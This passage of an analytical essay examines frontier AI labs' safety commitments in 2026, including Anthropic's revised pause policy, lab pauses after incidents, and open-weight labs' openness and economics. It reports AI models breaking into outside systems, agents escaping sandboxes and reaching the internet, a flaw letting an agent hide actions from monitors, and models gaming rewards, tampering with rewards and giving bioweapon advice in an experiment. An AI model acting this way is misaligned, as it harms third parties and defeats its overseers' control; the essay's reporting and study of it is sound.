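Anthropic therefore promises to wait if it is well ahead or if its rivals are careful too. The 2013 race model implies that a lab loses least by waiting when it is well ahead. Anthropic does not promise to wait in a close race with at least one careless rival, when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest.

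Uncertainty also favours continuing development. Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead applies only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close, but competitors hide their unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it will often not know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

Some readers thought version 3.0 meant that Anthropic would pause only in the listed situations. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes a little further and says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to show that Anthropic had broken it.

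### How capable is "highly capable"?

The first two commitments in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic has struggled to define. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Since July, a model has qualified if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, with automated research as a plausible main cause. The new speed must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest long period of progress it had seen before AI contributed much.

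Doubling the speed of progress is a bigger step than it sounds, because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective:

one year at the normal speed: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power

one year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Doubling the productivity of researchers might come nowhere near this, because they would still have to wait for chips and experiments.

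The July version also clarifies what happens if AI tools make research much faster but shortages or harder problems slow it down by the same amount, which could easily happen. Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress would stay constant and the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable aim, but it means that AI could do a large share of the research at Anthropic without triggering either promise to delay.

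### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic (2026) replaced its general pause commitment with new measures to make its decisions more transparent. The goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are public but not hard commitments, though Anthropic will try not to weaken them merely because it is failing to meet them. By April it had met two of the goals by launching several ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

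Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some it uses only internally, including any that carry out large-scale research without human involvement. In it, the company has to explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the overall danger, whereas a system card mostly describes one model.

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals would create most of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. That gives the trustees more influence over this decision than over an ordinary release, although Anthropic doesn't say what would happen to the model if they refused.

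Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the law requires the company to withhold. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers, which makes it harder to claim that management chose sympathetic ones.

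Anthropic has narrowed review by its own staff. In February it promised to show the complete reports to all employees with normal security clearance. Since July it has had to show them to at least 200 employees, about 4% of its staff in September, while the rest get a version with small omissions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive for a company growing so quickly. But it had cited the wide readership as a protection, because employees could object if the public version left out too much.

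### A broken promise or an honest correction

Williams and Freund, whose views are their own and not the Centre's, first reacted to version 3.0 rather negatively and then became more positive. They compare three things that Anthropic could have done when it couldn't provide the safeguards in time:

- Pause, fall behind, and in its own view lose the ability to do useful safety research.
- Keep the promise and use the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot.
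- Drop the promise openly and offer more transparency instead.

They prefer the third. They also point out that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing protection, and that they had never thought the company was likely to pause.

They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise to stop attracts journalists and perhaps regulators, but a company may attract neither if it publishes a long report admitting that the danger is high and then releases the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. They suggest Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. These measures would have been a fairly small burden.

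Harsher critics call the change a broken promise. Some say Anthropic employees repeatedly told them that the policy required the company to stop, and that people chose where to work partly because of it. Defenders reply that a new type of policy was always going to change a lot, and that its supporters had mainly hoped governments would turn such promises into law. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was dropping the implied promise of a unilateral pause, and argued that sufficient regulation didn't look likely.

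The critics seem right that people didn't know how conditional the promise was. An employee or a government official couldn't tell from a footnote about rivals that the company would reconsider the whole promise if it became too expensive. The defenders have a better case for dropping the promise. If Anthropic's leaders had already decided not to pause alone, keeping it would have misled people further. Still, the rewrite shows that a voluntary promise does little to bind a company whose board can change it. Anthropic's board needs only to consult the trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

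### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules, has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 edition, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system at one of these levels without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The same edition effectively committed OpenAI to pausing in some cases, because it had to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needed.

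Google DeepMind's position is looser. In 2025 it described the safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that it might not adopt them itself unless other developers adopted similar ones. It didn't attach conditions like OpenAI's.

OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old policy, because OpenAI starts with strong safeguards and needs a reason to lower them. Anthropic now starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or fall far enough behind. As written, OpenAI's rule is therefore the most demanding of the three, but a lab that wants to use the exception decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

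### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

None of the three labs had to decide that summer whether to invoke its clause about rivals. The danger came from their own systems. In July OpenAI's models had hacked four other services as well as Hugging Face, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic had then found three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. These are the main pauses that followed:

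| | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July–August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that the unreleased Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error | Unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests |
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier parts of their training |
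| Length | Two weeks for models due for release, longer for other work | 11 days | Several weeks for training |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests | Attempts by OpenAI's agents to break its defences | Lower-risk training |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the first pause. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed each type of work separately. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so capability research waited longest.

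The new monitoring system includes a small pause rule. If the system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is much closer to a real pause commitment than most of the language in safety frameworks, because it has a specific trigger, a deadline, and a default of stopping when staff are unsure.

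The September pause stopped more of OpenAI's work, including internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how it used the time. Its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own systems, which let them escape, move between machines and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

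OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, now without internet access. It announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards. They hadn't verified this, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that it was ready to restart.

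Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal a pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that the pause was partial. The company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, along with the higher-risk environments (simulated tasks or workplaces in which a model practises) it used for reinforcement learning. During the pause, it built a detector that blocks an attempted escape before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person.

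By 31 August both types of hacking test were running again, and so was most of the reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments remained closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better detector was available. Anthropic asked outside testers to keep models off the internet by default and to check before each evaluation that they were offline.

Anthropic's policy had not required any of this. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the policy dropped its references to hacking, which had been a capability under assessment but never a formal threshold. A threshold would have been little help, because it depends on tests, and Anthropic later wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A lab can therefore keep its commitment to pause and still not stop when it should, if its tests miss the problem.

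### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Its expected spending on compute allows a rough upper limit. If half of the $50 billion it planned to spend in 2026 went to research, as in 2025, then idling every research chip would waste:

$25 billion × 2/52 ≈ $960 million in two weeks

$25 billion × 11/365 ≈ $750 million in 11 days

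The actual waste was probably much smaller, because the labs could use many of the chips for other work. Both labs kept selling their existing models, so the pauses affected revenue only by delaying later models.

Those delays were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a week after restarting its largest planned run, and Anthropic released a new model later that month. Their pauses seem to have overlapped, so each company lost less ground than it would have by stopping alone. Nobody had arranged this overlap, which happened because the two labs had similar accidents at about the same time.

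GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a lost release. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the model, which had been planned for October, after it didn't reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Depending on the planned October date, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and OpenAI may have been able to reuse much of its work on the shelved model.

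Shelving the model was still a sacrifice, since OpenAI had paid for it and then decided not to sell it. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have waited until it had solved every problem, since the GPT-6.2 system card describes a weakness in how the model reports on its own work.

### Did it take damage to make them stop?

OpenAI insisted that the August measures were part of a general tightening of standards as models improved, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is partly convincing, because the signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking appeared before OpenAI had released it, and OpenAI's framework already required a halt for a Critical model without suitable safeguards. But OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest, and it extended monitoring to the rest only after the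 attack.

The damage in July seems to have made OpenAI quicker to stop work. In September a model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI contained it but still stopped more work than it had in August. It shelved GPT-6.1 because of internal tests, before any customer had used it. These decisions are better evidence of caution than the first pause, though OpenAI made them while regulators, journalists and its own staff were watching. Any company whose software breaks into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers, so even one that cared only about profit would have a reason to stop.

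Anthropic provides more useful evidence of a lab slowing down before any public damage. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. The model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. In the earlier example of a $700 million run lasting nearly five months, three days of training would cost about $14 million.

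In April Anthropic went further and froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It was creating environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and put them back only after they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

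Anthropic later ran an experiment that suggests this work mattered. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which a model could score well by cheating, then put it in simulations of recent incidents, with another AI faking the results of its actions. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other companies' simulated systems. It also tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader rewarded it. The same model didn't behave nearly as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

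The experiment doesn't show what would have happened without the freeze, because Anthropic used only faulty environments in it. In Anthropic's normal mix, a little over 10% of environments had problems, and not all of those involved cheating. The freeze also didn't prevent the July incidents. Some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic had paid too little attention to tests that other organisations ran.

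Anthropic also had commercial reasons for its work in the spring. A model that cheats on its tasks is worse at programming, and better security protects the company's most valuable property. By Dario Amodei's account, Anthropic had a lead of several months at the time, so it risked less by slowing down for a month than a lab that was behind would have. These measures show that a lab that is ahead can put safety before next month's product plans.

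Nobody has yet seen one of the three labs hold back for several months while a less careful rival overtakes it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, might eventually make such a delay more likely. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A lab would then have to justify continuing, instead of waiting for a test or an accident to give it a reason to stop. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this three days before it restarted its own training.

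## Labs outside the leading three that chose a different balance

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic face similar rivals and costs, so comparing them with each other can't show whether the cost of competing forces a lab to be secretive or its leaders choose to be. Five other developers have made different choices. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI publish how they build their models, and Meta has alternated between openness and secrecy. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing and publishes almost nothing, while Thinking Machines Lab gives its model away and charges customers for adapting it.

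### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek is a Chinese lab that Liang Wenfeng founded and still controls. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes most of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, such as the model's size, the chips, the amount of training text and the training time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The report also explains several other ways of saving compute:

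- Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier text, so long conversations need less memory.
- Much of the training uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual ones but faster to process.
- The model learns to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one.

A rival with good engineers could copy all of this. DeepSeek also released the weights, though not the training data.

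In January 2025 DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), and DeepSeek published its training recipe, whereas OpenAI had kept most of its recipe for o1 secret. DeepSeek's recipe relies on a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average. If the model writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is right, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. The right answer scores 0.75 above average, so the program makes answers like it more likely and answers like the other three slightly less likely. Using the group's average saves compute because the lab doesn't need to train a second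 large model to estimate what score to expect.

### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by adding up the chip-hours for pre-training, for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and for the final training after that:

2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 chip-hours

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

The figure is believable for what it covers. By the usual formula, pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have had to perform 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a little less than in the earlier example of a $700 million run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours using a different calculation. V3 was still unusually efficient. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips but performed no better, according to *Rethinking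 LLM Advancement* (2025).

But the sum leaves out the experiments that led to V3's design, failed runs, salaries, data, the cost of serving users, and the development of R1. If DeepSeek divided its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024, with more going to experiments than to final runs, the compute bill alone would at least double. The $2 is also an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for less than two months, and renting the same cluster for a year at that price would cost about $36 million. The $5.6 million covers one training run, yet people compared it with American labs' company-wide budgets of several billion dollars.

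### Who pays for DeepSeek

DeepSeek's money originally came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded, so no outside investor could demand a quick return. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said in 2024, as quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. He said the problem was restrictions on exports of advanced chips.

In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. It raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Liang supplied about $3 billion himself. Most of the other investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, where they have no votes and can't sell for five years. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports one exception, a Chinese state-backed fund that invested directly and kept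 its voting rights.

Liang promised investors that DeepSeek would keep releasing open-source technology. Like Anthropic's founders, he raised billions without giving up control, but he used that control to protect openness. His promise is no more binding than Anthropic's old promise to pause, and some investors have already pushed for more ways to charge users. The $7.4 billion round was small by American standards. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*.

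So far DeepSeek has remained open. It released V4 in April 2026, and in September it announced V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model, with another technical report (DeepSeek, 2026). The licence lets companies use the weights commercially. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests suggested the model's advantage was its low price more than its capability. In October, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reported that the low price had sent shares in Alibaba and two other Chinese rivals plummeting. That week DeepSeek's servers had been unreachable for about five hours, and some experts blamed a shortage of computing power. A company short of computing power loses fewer sales by releasing its weights, because other companies can serve customers it couldn't have served anyway.

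DeepSeek has been much less open about safety. The V3 report covers architecture and benchmarks at length but has nothing like the chapters on alignment and monitorability in OpenAI's system cards. According to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek left safety enforcement to users of its March 2025 version of V3. DeepSeek was also among the newcomers that lowered the average in the 2025 transparency index. Competition doesn't explain this well, because DeepSeek had already told its rivals how to build the model, and test results for dangerous capabilities would have helped them far less.

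### The Allen Institute's complete openness

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, shares even more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three main models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The institute released their weights, full training data, code, recipes and training logs, along with thousands of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training).

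Checkpoints let outsiders study how a model changes during training. For example, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on getting models to reply in the user's variety of a language, uses OLMo models from before and after successive stages of training. If a harmful behavior appears in one checkpoint but not in the one before it, researchers know which stage to examine. None of the three leading labs gives outsiders this kind of access to its flagship models.

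The OLMo models are far from the frontier, though. The institute described the trained versions of OLMo 2 as competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old, and GPT-4o mini, which was deliberately small. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the next generation, which was the best fully open model with 32 billion parameters and came within a few points of strong open-weight models in maths and programming. On one group of question-answering tests, it was slightly behind Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model that Meta had released more than a year earlier.

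Training a 32-billion-parameter model on, say, 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At the prices in the earlier example, that would cost $1.6 million, compared with $700 million for the frontier run. The institute can share everything partly because it has no lead to protect and doesn't depend on income from selling its models. Its work shows that complete openness is practical, but nobody has tried it with a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

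### Meta's change of policy, and change back

Meta can afford to build frontier models and makes most of its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. It released the weights of its Llama models for several years, but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. Mark Zuckerberg had signaled this change in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

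Meta soon returned to open weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model, and on 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) argues that people should be free to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and that open weights help safety research across the field. Zuckerberg has also argued that a few companies shouldn't control advanced AI, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. These arguments applied equally well in April, and Meta doesn't explain in its announcement why it kept the earlier versions closed.

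Competition is a plausible explanation. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), and Meta launched a newer model, Muse Wonder, in the same week. If Meta now withholds its newest work until something better is ready, its policy resembles Google DeepMind's embargo on research papers. Muse Wonder had excellent benchmark results, though thezvi found Meta's presentation of them suspicious in *AI #190*.

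Meta's licence is also stricter than DeepSeek's. Many developers can use Muse Spark Open for free, but it limits commercial use.

Meta disclosed more about safety than DeepSeek did. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, tested it under a written framework for severe risks and published a model card. But it released the model without the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon." Publishing the report after the release is worse for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Anyone with two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open, and Meta can't take back the copies if a reader of the report finds a serious mistake.

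### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, with a single goal and no plan to release products along the way. He wanted to avoid the commercial pressure that the other labs blame for their compromises. For about two years the company published no research, and its website had little more than a short mission statement and a link for job applicants, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

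Investors funded SSI anyway. It had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia put in several billion more in July 2026, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives a total of $7 billion for just over 50 employees, or well over $100 million per employee. The Nvidia deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year.

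This seems to show that a lab can raise billions without selling anything, although very few founders have Sutskever's reputation. It doesn't show that the arrangement can last. By August 2026 some investors were reportedly pressing him for progress towards a product, and one of them, Gavin Baker, expected SSI's first model within days. SSI doesn't appear to have launched it since.

SSI's secrecy is harder to blame on competition. It has no customers to lose, though its ideas are almost its only asset and a larger lab could use them faster. Sutskever said in 2023 that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly, so he probably would have run a secretive lab even without rivals. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia got rare access to SSI's research before investing. SSI could presumably give independent safety researchers similar access.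 So far, outsiders have no evidence that its approach is safer than anyone else's.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and promised that it would publish its research and code often. It has largely done so. The company runs a research blog called Connectionism, and in July 2026 it released the weights of its first model, Inkling, with a model card. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the architecture, training and reinforcement learning, and includes a section on safety.

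Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and its makers trained it on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost roughly $15 million at the earlier example's prices. The company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. It scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, more than any other open-weight model from the US at the time but less than the best Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*.

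Thinking Machines also benefited from other companies' openness. It used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to write some of Inkling's training data, which saved the new lab some of the work of catching up.

Thinking Machines plans to make money from Tinker, its service for adapting models to particular tasks, instead of from Inkling itself. Bostrom described this strategy in his paper on openness. A drawback for safety is that customers who adapt the model become responsible for checking that the new version is still safe, as The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* points out.

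Openness hasn't protected Thinking Machines from the competition for staff. Its co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. By July it had about 200 employees. In March it agreed with Nvidia to install a gigawatt of computing power, which would cost around $50 billion by the industry's rule of thumb. It raised $2 billion in its first round, so someone else will presumably have to finance most of that.

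In November, Thinking Machines Lab was trying to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation after talks at $50 billion failed, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*. The article also mentions a second open-weight model, Inkling 2 Small. DoNews labels the text as machine-generated, so the figures need confirmation.

### Four months behind

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. It compares them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months and 7 points, but the difference between the two estimates is too small to establish a trend.

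The four-month lag measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score, and the closed labs have usually improved since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a version of GPT from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for working out from photos how furniture fits together.

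Customers can already do valuable work with models this far behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. A lab can therefore release its weights and still have a competitive product. But none of the labs that release the weights of their best models was in the lead in late 2026, when thezvi's *AI #195* named Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the strongest new models.

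However, the lag doesn't show how much openness sets a lab back. DeepSeek has had trouble getting advanced chips and would probably be behind even if it published nothing. Labs that are behind also have less to lose by sharing, so some may be open because they are behind. And sharing may have shortened the lag, partly because open-weight developers train on each other's models. A leading lab would lose more by sharing. If Anthropic released the weights of its best model, other companies could sell access to it within days without having paid for the research, and Anthropic would still owe money for its data centres.

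The short lag also limits what a careful closed lab can achieve alone. If the lab puts strong safeguards on a dangerous capability, people may be able to download a model with the same capability a few months later and remove its safeguards. Defenders can still use those six or seven months to find and fix security flaws with the closed model.

Cost therefore gives a leading lab a real reason to keep its weights and best methods secret. It is a much poorer explanation for silence about safety. Among these five labs, the amount of safety information has little to do with how much money they have:

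| Lab | Funding | Method openness | Safety disclosure | Distance from the frontier in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder and his hedge fund; outside investors since June 2026 | High: weights and detailed papers, but not the data | Very little | Probably several months |
| Allen Institute for AI | Non-profit | Complete: weights, data, code, logs and checkpoints | Outsiders can study each stage of training themselves | Far behind, with much smaller models |
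| Meta | Advertising profits | Partial: some weights, under a restrictive licence | Framework and model card; full report promised after release | Unclear for Muse Wonder; its open model is an earlier one |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $7 billion from investors | None | None | Unknown, with no public model |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion first round; fees from Tinker | Fairly high: weights, research posts and an account of training | Model card | Behind the best open-weight models in July |

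## Whether a safety focus earns or costs a lab money

If safety work earned a lab more than it cost, competition would push every lab to do more of it, and a lab's promises and ownership would matter much less. Safety work could pay off if businesses pay more for a model that behaves reliably, if good researchers prefer an employer they trust, or if safety research improves the product.

### The alignment research behind chatbots

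The third way has already worked at least once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as an attempt to solve an alignment problem. Nobody can write a scoring rule for most of what people want. A programmer can write a rule to score a game of chess, but not to score "be helpful without doing harm", and a model trained on a bad rule learns to exploit it.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, published a method that learns the rule from people's choices:

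1. The model makes two attempts at a task, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each attempt a score, r, that predicts these choices.
3. The first model then trains to get high scores from the reward model, which can judge far more attempts than people have time for.

The scores predict choices through the equation

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

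If the two scores are equal, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. When people choose A nine times out of ten, training pushes the gap between the scores towards 2.2 points. The researchers used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used nearly the same method.

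This alignment research therefore had enormous commercial value, but the lab that pays for such research doesn't necessarily keep the profit. The 2017 paper was public, so every competitor could use its method. ChatGPT's success also intensified the race that now makes safety harder. And the method rewards whatever people rate highly, which can include flattery and confident mistakes. A lab that funded only the alignment research its customers liked might never fix these problems.

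### What Anthropic's revenue shows

Anthropic is the best test of whether businesses pay for safety, because it advertises its caution and sells mostly to companies. Its revenue rose from $4.59 billion in 2025 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. They include over half of the Fortune 500, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

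Anthropic's reputation for caution clearly hasn't kept businesses away. It is much harder to show that it attracted them. The quarterly figures for 2026, with the first quarter worked out by subtraction, are:

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

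Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February, and its revenue more than doubled in the next full quarter. Customers who were buying because of that promise should have bought less. Programming is a more likely cause of the growth, and Cloutier and colleagues credit it with making Anthropic rich.

In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed businesses that build on AI models. It put Claude's share of the code generation market at 42%, twice OpenAI's, and found that buyers tended to move to the best-performing model even when older ones had become much cheaper. Safety is hard to isolate in surveys, though, because a buyer who gives "security" as a reason for choosing a supplier may mean the security of its own data rather than whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

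Anthropic's third quarter also suggests that model quality matters more than reputation. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company returned to an operating loss. thezvi attributes the slowdown in growth largely to the models, since people disliked three Opus releases in a row while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's break-ins at other organisations also became public that quarter and may have reduced trust in it. But OpenAI gained ground at the same time, even though its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

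Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If so, these customers have the engineers to test a model thoroughly and don't need to rely on its maker's reputation.

A coding agent that deletes the wrong files or hides a failed test is both less safe and less useful, so customers who pay for quality are partly paying for reliability that safety researchers helped create. A clearer test of whether safety itself earns a lab money would be whether businesses pay extra for the more careful lab's model when two models do their work equally well.

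Customers also switch quickly to the newest models. More than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Slow progress therefore costs a lab revenue, and Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. It also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

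The share price is no better a test. In June, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a premium valuation for Anthropic would show that the market prefers safety to speed. Anthropic did list at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. But some investors had valued it at about $2 trillion until they saw its financial details, so they seem to have based their valuations on its growth.

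### Whether trust helps with hiring

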